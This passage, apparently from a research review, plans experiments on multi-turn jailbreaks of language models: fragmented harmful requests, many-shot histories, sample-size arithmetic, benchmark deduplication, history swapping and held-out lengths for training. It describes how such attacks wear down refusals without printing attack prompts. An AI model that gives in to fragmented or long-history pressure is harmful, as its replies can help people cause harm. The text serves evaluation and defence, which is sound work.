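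The fragmented and explicit versions differ in more than whether the aim is explicit. The fragments could contain factual details that belong in an answer, while the explicit version contained only the request, so some harmful replies to the fragments may have been easier to write. But 54% of the fragmented versions had at least one piece with a recognisable sign of danger, which should have made refusal easier.

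In the fragment tests, the final question x is harmless alone, so a good model answers it without a history and refuses it after the fragments. The usual difference in refusal rates, R(x, h) − R(x, no history), should therefore be large and positive. A value near zero means the model failed, whereas in a many-shot test it means the model succeeded. The follow-up questions about medicines, and perhaps some of the persistent user's later messages, partly resemble the fragment tests.

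### A test that separates the explanations

A modest experiment could distinguish most of these causes. It would use the same self-contained requests in four conditions:

- the request with no history
- the request after a harmless history with as many turns and tokens as the history of interest
- the request after the history of interest
- the request with no history, repeated in as many fresh chats as the history of interest has turns

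If the safe-response rates in the first three conditions are 95%, 92% and 85%, the added length accounts for about 3 points and the content for another 7. The repeated attempts are compared with the multi-turn conversations. If 45% of six-turn conversations contain an unsafe reply, and six fresh attempts at the same requests produce at least one in 25% of cases, repeated chances could explain 25 of the 45 points. The other 20 would need another cause, such as the history or the wording of the earlier messages.

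A harmless history made up entirely of helpful answers may encourage the model to keep answering, as harmless dialogues seemed to do in some of the Llama models that Kim and colleagues tested. Plain prose of the same length would be a useful second control. The judge should see only the request and the reply, and people should check a sample from every condition separately. Running harmless requests through the same conditions would show whether a change in refusals depends on the requests being harmful.

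The number of requests depends on the smallest change that matters. A common standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size. For a fall in the safe-response rate from 95% to 85%, the usual approximation for two separate groups is

n = [1.96·√(2 · 0.90 · 0.10) + 0.84·√(0.95 · 0.05 + 0.85 · 0.15)]² / 0.10² ≈ 140

The 0.90 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen significance level and power. Each condition needs about 140 independent requests. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% would take about 435. The study of full context windows used 50, which is enough to detect only a fall of about 20 points or more.

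Using the same requests in every condition can reduce the number needed, because a paired analysis compares each request with itself. If 10% of requests change from safe to unsafe and none change back, about 76 requests are enough. Pairing doesn't reduce the number if the results in the two conditions are unrelated. Planning for 140 is safer, since nobody knows in advance which case applies.

Ten replies to each of 14 requests provide less information than one reply to each of 140 requests, because replies to the same request tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between replies to the same request is 0.5, the 140 replies provide about as much information as 25 independent ones.

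Public test sets can also contain fewer independent requests than their size suggests. When Song and colleagues merged requests with similar meanings, AdvBench shrank from 520 requests to 125 and HarmBench from 200 to 155. Some of the removed requests may have matched one in another collection rather than one in the same set, but a researcher who needs 140 independent requests should probably still draw on more than one source.

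### Scripted and model-written histories

A scripted history gives every model the same text, so differences between models come from how they respond to it. It also lets a researcher change one earlier reply without changing the rest. However, a model may treat replies differently if it would never have written them, and current models can sometimes tell such replies from their own.

Letting the model write its own replies is closer to ordinary use, but each model then responds to a history it helped create. Jamil and Schmitt acknowledge this limit in their medication test. For example, the wording of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own first replies may have contributed to its high collapse rate.

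Swapping histories between models can separate the effect of the history from the effect of the model. Suppose model A replies safely 70% of the time after its own histories and 88% after model B's, while B replies safely 75% of the time after A's histories and 90% after its own. Changing the history shifts the rate by 15 to 18 points, while changing the model shifts it by only 2 to 5. A developer who tested each model only on its own histories would see a 20-point gap and might wrongly conclude that B is much better at refusing the final request. The swap works best when the user's messages make sense after either model's replies, so it suits scripted users better than users who react to what the model says.

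### Lengths to keep out of training

A developer who trains on long histories also has to keep some lengths out of training and use them for testing. Ackerman and Panickssery did not test histories longer than those in their training data, and neither did the original study of recovery training for prefilled replies.

One plan would be to train on histories of 1 to 8 and 17 to 32 examples, then test on 9 to 16 and on 64, 128 and 256. Testing on 9 to 16 would show whether the model can handle an unfamiliar length between familiar ones, and the longer histories would show whether the protection extends beyond the lengths used in training. Doubling the length at each step suits the many-shot power law. At least one test should come close to the limit of the context window, where some models' behavior changed abruptly.

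For closed models, outsiders usually don't know which lengths the training covered. Developers could publish the range without releasing the data. Test histories can also end up in later training sets. Ulurmak and Kurban suggest that evaluations in general combine a stable set of items with new, unpublished ones. When testing the effect of history, researchers could use the stable items to compare model versions and the new ones to check whether a flat curve holds for conversations the model has never seen.
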